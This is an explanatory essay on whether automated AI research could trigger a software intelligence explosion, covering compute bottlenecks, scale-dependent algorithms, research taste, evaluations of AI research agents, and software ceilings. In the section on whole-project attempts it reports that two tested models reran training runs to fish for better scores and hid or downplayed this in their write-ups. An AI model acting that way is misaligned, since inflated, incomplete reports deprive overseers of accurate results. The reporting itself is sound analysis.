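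Davidson's reply fails if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. Suppose a company has 1,000 units of compute for research and another 1,000 for its largest training run, and a useful experiment takes 1% as much compute as that run, or 10 units. The company can run 100 experiments. If software becomes twice as efficient, repeating an old experiment takes 5 units, so the company can run 200. But if it uses the gain to train a stronger model with the same 1,000 units, an experiment at 1% of the new scale again takes 10 units, and the company can run only 100. In the equation, A multiplies both research compute and training compute, so it cancels out of their ratio and the number of experiments stays fixed. An explosion with σ below 1 then again requires φ above 1.

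A company could avoid this by training models of the same ability with less and less compute, instead of more capable ones, and using the compute it saves to run more experiments. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* suggests that an automated company could aim for a training run of about 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations), roughly a thousandth of what it might otherwise use in the next several years. The compute for one run of the larger size would be enough for a thousand experiments at the full target scale.

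In doing so, the company would give up some of the gains from larger models. At first, the explosion would be in how efficiently AI runs rather than how capable it is. Davidson thinks the company could do this for a while and then build superintelligence using its enormous workforce, or a much larger training run with the improved algorithms. This would work only if the algorithms it finds at the smaller scale remain good at the larger scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that some of the most important past improvements gave their largest gains only at large scale, a compute bottleneck that some earlier analyses of an explosion ignored.

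## Do results from small experiments hold at large scale?

If the number of chips is fixed, automated researchers would have to learn mostly from small training runs. That works well if ideas that help small models help large ones just as much. Many ideas do, but some help only small models, and scale-dependent algorithms help small models a little and large models much more.

### Forecasting large runs from small ones

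Developers can partly allow for this. They train a series of small models, measure each one's loss, and fit a curve called a scaling law:

L = L₀ + A · C^(−α)

- L is the loss, and L₀ is the part of it that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable.
- C is training compute, counted in operations.
- A and α (alpha) are constants that researchers estimate from the small runs. A larger α means that loss falls faster as compute grows.

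Researchers then extend the curve to the size they want to train. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, was the lead author of a 2020 paper that drew the wrong advice from small experiments. The paper implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as much data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced a model called Chinchilla, found that size and data should grow about equally, in this case by a factor of roughly 3.2 each.

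Later work traced the error partly to the small size of the original models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the extra compute needed to follow the old advice. At 10^20 operations, the advice takes about 1.2 times as much compute as necessary, a difference almost nobody would notice, but at 10^25 operations it takes more than 40 times as much.

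Small runs can also make an idea look helpful when it would be harmful at large scale. In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), James Tillman cites a study of data filtering, which removes poor text from training data. Filtering helped models trained with little compute, but with enough compute, not filtering at all worked best.

Poor tuning is another source of error. A study with better settings found hardly any gap between two methods of training transformers, SGD and the newer Adam, though researchers had long thought SGD was inherently worse. Automated researchers could search for good settings much more thoroughly than people do, but each search uses compute.

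### Where the measured gains came from

By one estimate, software progress cut the compute needed to pretrain a language model to a given level 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, later studied which inventions were behind that reduction.

The researchers started with a small modern transformer and replaced one component at a time with an older version, measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from the transformer, gives 21.7-fold, but the combined gain was only 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for inventions they didn't test, the researchers could account for less than a 100-fold gain at this scale.

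They then trained models of many sizes to see whether the gains grew with compute. They compared the modern transformer with a "retro" transformer, which lacked most of the later improvements, and with an LSTM, the kind of network many language models used before the transformer. The two transformers had almost the same α, 0.093 and 0.089, so the later improvements helped about as much at every size. The LSTM's α was only 0.067. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the removable part of the loss by about 19% for the modern transformer and 14% for the LSTM.

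This difference compounds. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. By the fitted curves, each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 10^22 operations, and added estimates for other changes:

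| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 compute | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data (Chinchilla) | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total gain, measured on a log scale because the gains multiply. At 10^16 operations, by contrast, all the changes together might give only a 20-fold gain, less than the roughly 32-fold hardware gain expected from Moore's law over a decade.

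The total is uncertain because this evidence that small runs can be a poor guide to large ones is itself extrapolated from small runs. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and Epoch AI objects that an earlier version of the paper extended its curves by five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the transformer's α and the LSTM's were 25% larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, although the same two changes would still account for most of it.

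The paper may also understate how much gains depend on scale. It counts mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each piece of text, as a twofold gain at every scale. Tillman cites one study that estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10^20. In both studies, the gain keeps growing with compute.

If the gain from an innovation depends on scale, the measured speed of software progress depends on which older model is used for comparison. Suppose a company trains the same mixture-of-experts design every year with more compute and invents nothing new. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency would appear to grow by about 63% a year if the company compared each model with an LSTM. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the growth would be zero if mixture-of-experts gives a twofold gain at every scale.

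### How much came from better data

Epoch AI gives two explanations for fast software progress, scale dependence and better data. It compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a model released almost six years later. If software improved tenfold a year, the newer model should have been about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. Over the same period, developers moved from raw web text to heavily filtered and often AI-written data aimed at the skills they wanted. Epoch AI attributes much of the progress to this change, but isn't sure that better data can explain that much, because some studies that tried to exclude AI-written data still found very fast progress.

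Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the effect of data in small models, using public datasets and model recipes from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, better data reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Together, they improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, compared with about threefold in the best-known earlier estimate. Patel and Han think their figure is lower partly because their runs were too small to show gains that depend on scale.

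They also doubt that data would matter as much in large models. A small model has little capacity, so developers have to choose its training text carefully, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. The advantage they report for data could therefore be partly due to the small size of the models.

If better data does drive progress at large scale, that strengthens the case for an explosion in one way. Epoch AI suggests that training compute may limit data improvements less, so an explosion might be possible just from building better practice tasks for AI. Patel and Han also report Ryan Greenblatt's point that many past data improvements are the kind automated researchers could find by trying them.

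However, past improvements in data have drawn on what people already know, as when developers filtered human writing or paid experts to demonstrate their work. In Forethought's essay on data bottlenecks, Davidson argues that once training data matches the best human work, AI will have to create anything better by itself. Davidson expects this to slow an explosion but not to stop it from accelerating, because the added difficulty would be about the same at every later stage. If the added difficulty grew from stage to stage, progress could stop accelerating.

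### Did growing compute inflate the estimates of r?

Skeptics base two objections on scale dependence, and people often confuse them. The first is that growth in training compute made past software progress look faster than it was, so estimates of r, the returns to research effort, are too high. The second is that researchers limited to small experiments won't find or recognize the best ideas. A reader commenting on Epoch AI's essay asked for a similar distinction between limits from training compute and limits from experiment compute.

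The first objection is about the growth rate of software, which is the numerator of r. If a company adopts a scale-dependent algorithm and then trains with a thousand times more compute, the algorithm's measured gain rises without any further invention. That extra gain would not occur in an explosion with a fixed supply of chips.

Tillman estimated the size of the effect from the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10^18 operations, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. In September 2026 Davidson considered a slowdown of this size possible and wrote that halving r in this way "could very plausibly block" an explosion.

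But Tillman's result depends on the level at which compute is fixed. A company with 2025's compute in 2017 would have received almost all of the transformer's gain as soon as it switched. An explosion would start with far more than 10^18 operations for training, so new scale-dependent algorithms would give much larger gains from the start. The more basic problem is that most of the reconstructed gain came from one switch, and it is hard to estimate a smooth relationship between effort and progress from so few large events.

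In November, Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, concluded that the bias is probably small. The argument uses invented numbers. In 2025 a company trains its best model with 10^25 operations. In 2026 it trains a better one with new methods and 3 × 10^25 operations. The company calculates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the efficiency gain is:

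10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^25) ≈ 3.3

The company would remove the effect of growing compute by training a smaller model with its 2026 methods and only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match this model, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5, and the bias is the difference between 3.3 and 2.5.

Because r is based on growth rates, the two figures should be compared by their logarithms. The logarithm of 2.5 is 24% smaller than that of 3.3, so the corrected r would also be 24% lower. This would weaken the proponents' case much less than halving r, but it could still matter because many estimates of r are close to 1.

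Davidson argues that companies probably measure progress every few months, which leaves less time for compute to grow between measurements. The table extends the example to other intervals. It assumes that compute triples every year, new methods arrive steadily, and their gains grow with scale as in Davidson's example.

| Time between measurements | Measured gain per year | Gain per year at fixed compute | Cut to r | A measured r of 1.4 becomes |
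| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 2.7× | 2.5× | 7% | 1.30 |
| 1 year | 3.3× | 2.5× | 24% | 1.07 |
| 2 years | 4.4× | 2.5× | 39% | 0.86 |

So Davidson is right that frequent measurement would make the bias small, at least with these numbers. Whether companies measure this way is uncertain, though Davidson suspects that this kind of calculation is behind rumors of tenfold yearly efficiency gains at AI companies. Most published estimates of r instead use public models from many developers over several years, and Epoch AI points out that the statistical estimates tend to assume that gains don't depend on scale. The published estimates may therefore be biased even if companies' own figures are nearly unbiased.

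Recent disclosures show that companies track their pretraining closely. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's loss measurements, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's figures cover 13 models tested on the same data, and that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous years. But falling loss over time reflects both better software and more compute, so the measurements don't show how well the new methods would have done with the old amount of compute, which is what Davidson's correction needs.

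One reading of OpenAI's curve would make the bias larger. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once and followed it with larger and larger runs. If OpenAI compared only its released models, the gap between discovery and measurement would be closer to the last row of the table than the first. However, OpenAI could have measured the new methods more often in internal tests.

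Compute may have played a smaller part at Anthropic. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes the company as saying that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 operations, and many used considerably less. A reply points out that this covers only most of the models released this year, so the newest ones may have used more. If training compute grew little between models, it can't have inflated the measured gains much, but we can't tell how fast it grew from an upper limit alone.

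Epoch AI's essay weighs the first objection against evidence that software progress is faster than was assumed in earlier estimates. Its author now thinks an explosion is less likely than before, and gives about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. This is within the 10–40% range Davidson gave in 2025 for an explosion of that size.

### Can researchers recognize a good idea in a small run?

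Davidson's correction doesn't address the second objection. It measures how much the 2026 methods would gain with 2025's compute, which is possible only after the company has found those methods. It therefore can't account for ideas that researchers would have missed if their experiments had been smaller.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) argues that the biggest past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and confirm. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago reviewed the history of language models and tested several improvements on a model with 165 million parameters. Three improvements that work at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold. The team credited scale-dependent advances with gains of 10- to 50-fold or more, and with perhaps 99% of the total historical gain.

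Small experiments can lead researchers to overlook an idea. In 2019, researchers tested multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, mainly on small models. Memory wasn't a problem for those models, so the benefits weren't obvious, but the method later became important in large ones. Reasoning training is a more extreme case. A model learns from its successful attempts, so it has to succeed some of the time. Epoch AI thinks the method would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as weak as GPT-2.

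Small experiments also often produce misleading successes. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A company can catch these by paying for a larger test. Ideas that fail in small experiments but would work at large scale are a worse problem, because nobody has a reason to run the larger test.

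The transformer is a partial counterexample. Gundlach and colleagues' final experiments took only eight chips and three days, and they clearly showed the transformer's steeper curve. An automated researcher could have spotted its promise without a large run by comparing curves instead of results at one size. But Gundlach and colleagues knew what they were looking for and had years of published advice on good settings. They also warn that some algorithms might hurt small models but help large ones. Researchers could identify such an algorithm from a curve fitted to small runs only if its disadvantage was already shrinking as the models grew.

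Davidson's earlier point that progress didn't slow as near-frontier experiments became scarcer suggests that researchers can extrapolate from smaller ones. Josephson calls this a fair point but suspects it overlooks how much "small" experiments have grown. A test on dozens or hundreds of H100 chips is small compared with GPT-4's training run but enormous by the standards of a few years ago. Josephson thinks such mid-sized tests are probably large enough to identify promising scale-dependent ideas.

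Proponents can argue from this answer that if mid-sized tests are enough, an automated company could keep running them with the chips it has. Skeptics can point out that past researchers could also make their tests larger every few years, which a company with a fixed number of chips could do only by running fewer tests.

DeepSeek offers some evidence that a company can use scale-dependent methods with much less compute than its rivals. Josephson notes that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The methods that helped DeepSeek most were scale-dependent, but this doesn't show that DeepSeek could have discovered all of them alone.

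Better software might also lower the scale at which an idea starts to work. For example, reasoning training needs a model that can already solve some problems, and better software reduces the compute needed to train one. Efficiency gains would help less with ideas that depend on model size itself, which may include multi-query attention, since its usefulness depends on the memory demands of large models.

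Tillman thinks larger runs make good ideas easier to recognize, because a large advantage shows even when an idea is poorly implemented. If nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, a badly built one would still clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale. On this view, growing compute has partly made up for imperfect research taste, and that help would stop growing if the supply of chips were fixed. Tillman and Davidson discuss what this means for automated researchers with small experiment budgets in Forethought's podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026).

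But Tillman allows that scale dependence could also favor an explosion, because each increase in compute may make a new pool of algorithms useful, and the next pool could be richer than the last. If an explosion began when companies could train with 10^32 operations, there might be many algorithms to find that don't work at 10^27. Past progress would then be weak evidence both for and against an explosion.

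Automated researchers could also look for many improvements that work at every scale, or for ideas that make unusually good use of the compute they have. Epoch AI's essay argues that both are probably hard to find, since people would otherwise have found more of them already, but allows that a very large and capable AI workforce might succeed. If the supply of chips stayed fixed, that workforce could run only a few large tests, so much would depend on how well it chose which ideas to test.

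## Can AI supply the judgment that research needs?

Research taste is the skill of choosing worthwhile questions and experiments and interpreting the results. It matters more when chips are scarce because it increases the progress from each experiment. A researcher with good taste drops a weak idea before using many chips on it, but sticks with a promising one after a disappointing first test.

Suppose a company can afford 100 large experiments a year and five of them lead to improvements. If it chose experiments well enough for 20 to succeed, it would make as much progress as a rival with the old success rate and four times the chips. Better judgment can therefore partly replace compute. But once all 100 experiments succeed, which is 20 times the original rate, the company can do better only by finding ideas that bring larger gains.

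### What better taste would be worth

The AI Futures Project's forecasting model treats research effort as a product of two things:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Throughput is the rate at which a company can run experiments, and it depends on coding labor and experiment compute. Taste is the average value of an experiment.

In a model like this, better taste alone can accelerate progress. Suppose the number of experiments stays fixed, and that β in the standard model is 0.5 and λ is 1, so each doubling of software makes the next one take 1.41 times as much research effort. If each doubling improves AI systems' taste by 50%, the next doubling takes 6% less time than the last. If it improves their taste by only 20%, the next doubling takes 18% longer, so progress slows.

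The forecasts for *AI 2027* depended heavily on such gains. The AI Futures Project estimated that AI systems able to do all the coding would make AI R&D about five times as fast, and that systems able to beat people at the whole job would make it about 25 times as fast. The extra factor of five comes from research skills other than engineering, mainly taste. If AI mastered only the engineering, the speed-up would stay near five times.

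### Can developers train it?

Lambert and a proponent of the explosion argued about this in the comments on Lambert's April 2025 response to *AI 2027*. The proponent thought even the fivefold figure was too high and guessed that automated coding alone would speed up research about threefold, but also expected AI to learn the rest of the job. With a fixed supply of chips and no help from AI, people might need three to ten years to get from automated coding to automated research.

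The proponent's main reason was that developers can turn parts of research taste into training tasks. They can check whether an AI system's idea improved a model's performance, at least in a small experiment, and reward the system if it did. They can also train the system to forecast the results of training runs. Skills that AI systems learn this way might carry over to decisions that are harder to check, as many of their skills already have.

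Lambert answered that the areas where models were improving didn't necessarily give them better "logic, scientific reasoning, and intuition." Lambert also attributed faster research to compute rather than ability. The proponent thought the first point might be the crux, because if training brings almost no progress on those abilities, AI will get stuck before it can automate research, however fast the coding becomes.

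Another reader asked why models that come up with good ideas wouldn't also be better at choosing between them. Someone replied that a model that produces enough ideas will produce some better than ours, but those are useless if it can't identify them. They added that the largest training runs are risky bets that rely on intuition more than people realize.

Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, because a computer can check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, explains that the method is difficult to use when nobody can define success clearly or confirm it quickly, as when choosing a research direction. Developers can also attempt only a few very large training runs, so they can train an AI's judgment about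 small experiments with far fewer resources than its judgment about large ones. How well that judgment transfers from small experiments to large ones depends partly on how well small results predict large ones.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls research taste and judgment a human advantage "for now," but suggests that taste may be another ability that AI systems lack for a while and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. The company acknowledges that it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce the judgment to choose problems, and that more compute and data might not account for the difference between a competent researcher and a great one.

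Some proponents think AI research needs less taste than people assume. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, quotes Toby Ord's observation that there is very little evidence that current AI can "ask powerful questions" in mathematics. Patel accepts this but argues that it matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand concepts, and solving narrow problems is only a means to that. AI companies mainly want recipes that make training cheaper or models smarter, even if nobody knows why they work. Patel thinks much of the work is persistence and combining known ideas. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas has argued that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier, and many researchers had already identified attention, its central mechanism, before the 2017 paper.

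Anthropic similarly argues that ideas as important as the transformer have arrived years apart, and that most progress in between has come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

If Patel is right, AI should already do well when someone gives it a research problem with a clear score. Tests so far have given mixed results.

### Choosing between ideas

In June 2025, Wen and colleagues published *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, which directly tested whether a model can recognize a good idea. They collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers and trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs to predict which idea had scored better on a set of benchmarks. They also gave the model a tool for finding related papers.

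On 1,585 pairs published after the underlying model's training data ended, the system picked the winner 77% of the time. In natural language processing, the system scored 64.4%, while 25 human experts recruited for comparison scored 48.9%. On unpublished ideas, the system scored 63.6%. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, had the same search tool but not the special training, and it did no better than chance. These results support the view that developers can train at least this part of research taste.

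Even a 64% success rate could save a lot of compute. Suppose a company has eight ideas and enough compute to test one. A random choice finds the best idea 12.5% of the time. If the system compares the ideas in pairs over three knockout rounds and is right 64.4% of the time in each, it finds the best one about 27% of the time (0.644³). That is about twice the random rate, and it requires no extra experiments.

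Beating the experts is less impressive than it looks, because they did about as well as chance. Researchers may judge much better on projects they know well. Someone had also already thought of both ideas in every pair, and choosing between two ideas is easier than deciding what to work on. Finally, results in conference papers may not hold at the scale of the largest models.

Anthropic tested a more ordinary kind of judgment, choosing what to do next. It found 129 moments in real research sessions from January to March 2026 when a researcher had followed an unhelpful lead. It showed various Claude models only the work up to each of those moments and asked what they would do. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. It preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model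 in November 2025, 51% of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison with people is unfair, because it chose moments when the person was known to have gone wrong. A model could make the better choice at most of these moments and still choose worse than researchers do over a whole session. The comparison between models is more informative, since both faced the same moments, though the judge is also Claude and may prefer suggestions that resemble its own.

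The most striking result in favor of AI judgment comes from an AI safety project that Anthropic published in April 2026. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and left them to propose ideas, test them and share what they found. Success was measured by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97%.

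If the reference points were scores of 60 and 80, the people would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times the two researchers' working hours, and used about $18,000 of compute. Anthropic reports that the agents designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models." The agents therefore showed that they could choose experiments well when they had a score to measure their progress, but not that they could choose a problem or find a method that works at production scale.

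### Attempts at whole projects

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI could invent a new training method. Epoch AI chose a recent human invention that the tested models had never seen, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It gave 3,000 hours of chip time each to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 and asked for a new method that would beat a strong existing one. The models had no internet access.

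On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it also made training slower. When Epoch AI compared results at similar training times and excluded changes that broke the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also misreported their results. When they made little progress, they reran nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints." Yet Sol left the reruns out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only briefly. Reading results honestly is part of research taste, and an automated company that misled itself this way would waste experiments on methods that don't work.

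Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so they no longer had to invent anything, but they still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest with a partial version of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several negative experiments. This was partly a failure of execution, as Owen and Bye conclude, but also one of judgment, because Fable 5.1 abandoned a method that was known to work.

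The task had a clear score and quick experiments, the conditions Patel thinks favor AI, so the result counts against the idea that these conditions are enough. But it covers only one invention, and it compares AI with a human success that Epoch AI picked after the fact. Other human teams may have used as much compute on similar problems and found nothing worth publishing, and nobody knows how a typical human team would have done on this problem.

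Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a less structured test. They took two research questions from unpublished work, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers, and had agents investigate them and write papers. The original researchers then reviewed the papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the reviewers rejected both papers. The team repeated the test with a second model and a different set of tools, and found the same kinds of failure. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) adds that the coauthors recorded their predictions before the runs, which makes it harder for them to claim afterward that they had expected the outcome.

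Two questions are too few to estimate how often AI would succeed. Reviewers who have spent months on a question may also prefer answers like their own, and no comparison group of human researchers tried the same questions. Chan and colleagues report a different test, in which an automated system came up with ideas, tested them and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops usually have lower standards than the main conference, so the two results are compatible.

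The AI company Prime Intellect also had agents do AI research without internet access, on a task with fast feedback. None of them found a fundamentally new method, and the ingredients that worked best resembled published ones. But models differed widely in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. This suggests that at least some of today's models have some research taste, because if none did, they should all have chosen about equally badly.

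### The work between tasks

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in its report *Research acceleration* that it had an automated "research intern," which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company says that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

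A November follow-up from OpenAI estimated how often agents finish research tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success also varied by type of work. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Writing that code is engineering, and a computer can check much of it, so the difference between coding and judgment doesn't fully explain where today's agents fail.

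OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The success rate would rise even without better agents if researchers had learned which tasks suit them, while a shift to harder tasks would make the figures understate the agents' improvement. In either case, a person had already decided that each task was worth doing, so the rates are weak evidence of the agents' research taste.

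Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that the share of the company's R&D work that AI leads with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26%. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work logs, Slack messages and other internal documents. Claude studied how people and AI had done each kind of task, and separate Claude graders rated AI's role in it on a six-level scale proposed by Epoch AI. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but none reached the top level, at which AI needs no human involvement.

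Claude both did the work and graded it, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. A more basic limitation is that the index counts tasks, while Narayanan, in the note posted by aisnakeoil, expects people to keep the "interstitial" work between them. This might include noticing that two projects are answering the same question, or that a result matters for a reason nobody had in mind when they ordered the experiment. He interprets the top level of Anthropic's scale as full autonomy on individual tasks. On that reading, the index could reach 100% at that level while people still decided how the tasks fit together.

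Anthropic draws nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar division of labor. It argues that progress would still accelerate and compound even if Claude never acquired good research taste. In its scenario, people would spend most of their time setting directions, which used to be less than a tenth of the work, and each person would steer far more research than before.

The two positions are closer than they seem. By Amdahl's law, if setting directions takes 5% of a researcher's time and AI does everything else almost instantly, each researcher can direct up to 20 times as many projects, provided there are enough chips to run them. With a fixed staff, research could then speed up further only if the human share kept shrinking or people found faster ways of doing their part. A 40-fold speed-up, for instance, would require a human share of 2.5%. A fixed human share therefore allows a large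 one-time gain but not an explosion, so when Anthropic uses the word "compound", it assumes that the share will keep falling.

Some evidence suggests that it is falling. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. These are problems with no clear specification, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. In one case, an upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computers. Claude took about two hours to trace the fault to one obscure setting, a task that would normally have taken a person two or three days.

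Claude again judged success, and the success rate can change when people ask for different things. But the result suggests that how much people must specify isn't fixed, since they used to have to explain the method as well as the goal. They still have to supply the goal, and Anthropic agrees that large gaps in performance remain when Claude has to choose one.

### How fast the scores are moving

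Any test of AI judgment can become outdated within months. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 already had successors when Epoch AI published its results, and Owen and Bye expect that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

The best-known measure of this pace is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models by November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would reach 160 hours, a month of full-time work, in about nine months.

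The individual figures are noisy. In January, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. But the 95% interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long they would take a person. November's figure of 27 hours was close to the original forecast, although the new tasks prevent an exact comparison.

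METR's update also included tasks that require more judgment than the checkable tasks it uses to measure time horizons. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability. Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Kinniment and colleagues find that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. But counting the designs that METR would use can't show this improvement while the count is zero, because it would be zero whether or not models were getting closer to producing one.

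## How far could software improve before it hits a limit?

Better judgment, like more compute, would help an automated company improve its software faster, but it wouldn't change how good software can get. Any given set of chips must limit how capable its software can be, since nobody expects a pocket calculator to match a top scientist, however clever its program.

Software progress can accelerate and still hit a ceiling early. If software could only become 30 times better, a high r would just get it there sooner. A ceiling also rules out the infinite growth whose conditions Ord worked out, so what matters is how many doublings happen before progress slows.

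Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, gives the most detailed estimate. It puts the limit on software efficiency 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the software that first fully automates AI R&D, so software could still become between a million and ten quadrillion times as efficient. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and are especially uncertain about the distance to the limit.

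### From full automation to the human brain

Davidson and Houlden first compare AI training with human learning. They assume that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second and that a person learns for 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds:

10^15 operations per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 operations

They then assume that the first system to automate AI R&D takes 10^28 operations to train, a tenth of what Epoch AI thought the largest company could manage by 2030. That is 10,000 times as much as a person needs, so the efficiency of AI training could improve by four orders of magnitude before it matched that of human learning. Both inputs are uncertain, so they use a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

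The comparison also assumes that a trained AI does as much useful research per operation as a brain does. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which is 900 times the labor. A company with 10^21 operations a second could run the equivalent of a million brains. If it had 1,000 researchers, it would have 1,000 brain equivalents per researcher, close to the 900 in the definition.

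The result depends directly on the 10^28 figure. Anthropic has said that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 operations. If a model that used 10^26 operations automated AI research, only two orders of magnitude would remain, because software improvements would already have closed the rest of the gap.

The 10^24 operations don't include the evolution that produced the brain. The brain still proves that such an efficient learner can exist, so the omission doesn't undermine the estimate of the ceiling. But the comparison doesn't show how hard it would be for AI researchers to find one.

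### Beyond the brain

Davidson and Houlden then list ways in which a learner could be more efficient than a person:

| Source of gain | Reason | Estimated gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More data | People die before they have learned all that a brain of this size could | 10–100,000× |
| More relevant data | An expert spends only part of life studying the field | 3–10× |
| Better data | Most teaching material is far from ideal | 3–300× |
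| Fewer physical constraints | Brain signals are slow, and each connection changes using only local information | 3–100× |
| Combining the best human traits | People differ widely in ability | 3–10× |
| A better learning algorithm | Evolution searches blindly, and the genome can hold only a limited design | 3–30× |
| Better coordination | AI systems could share their internal states instead of talking | 3–10× |

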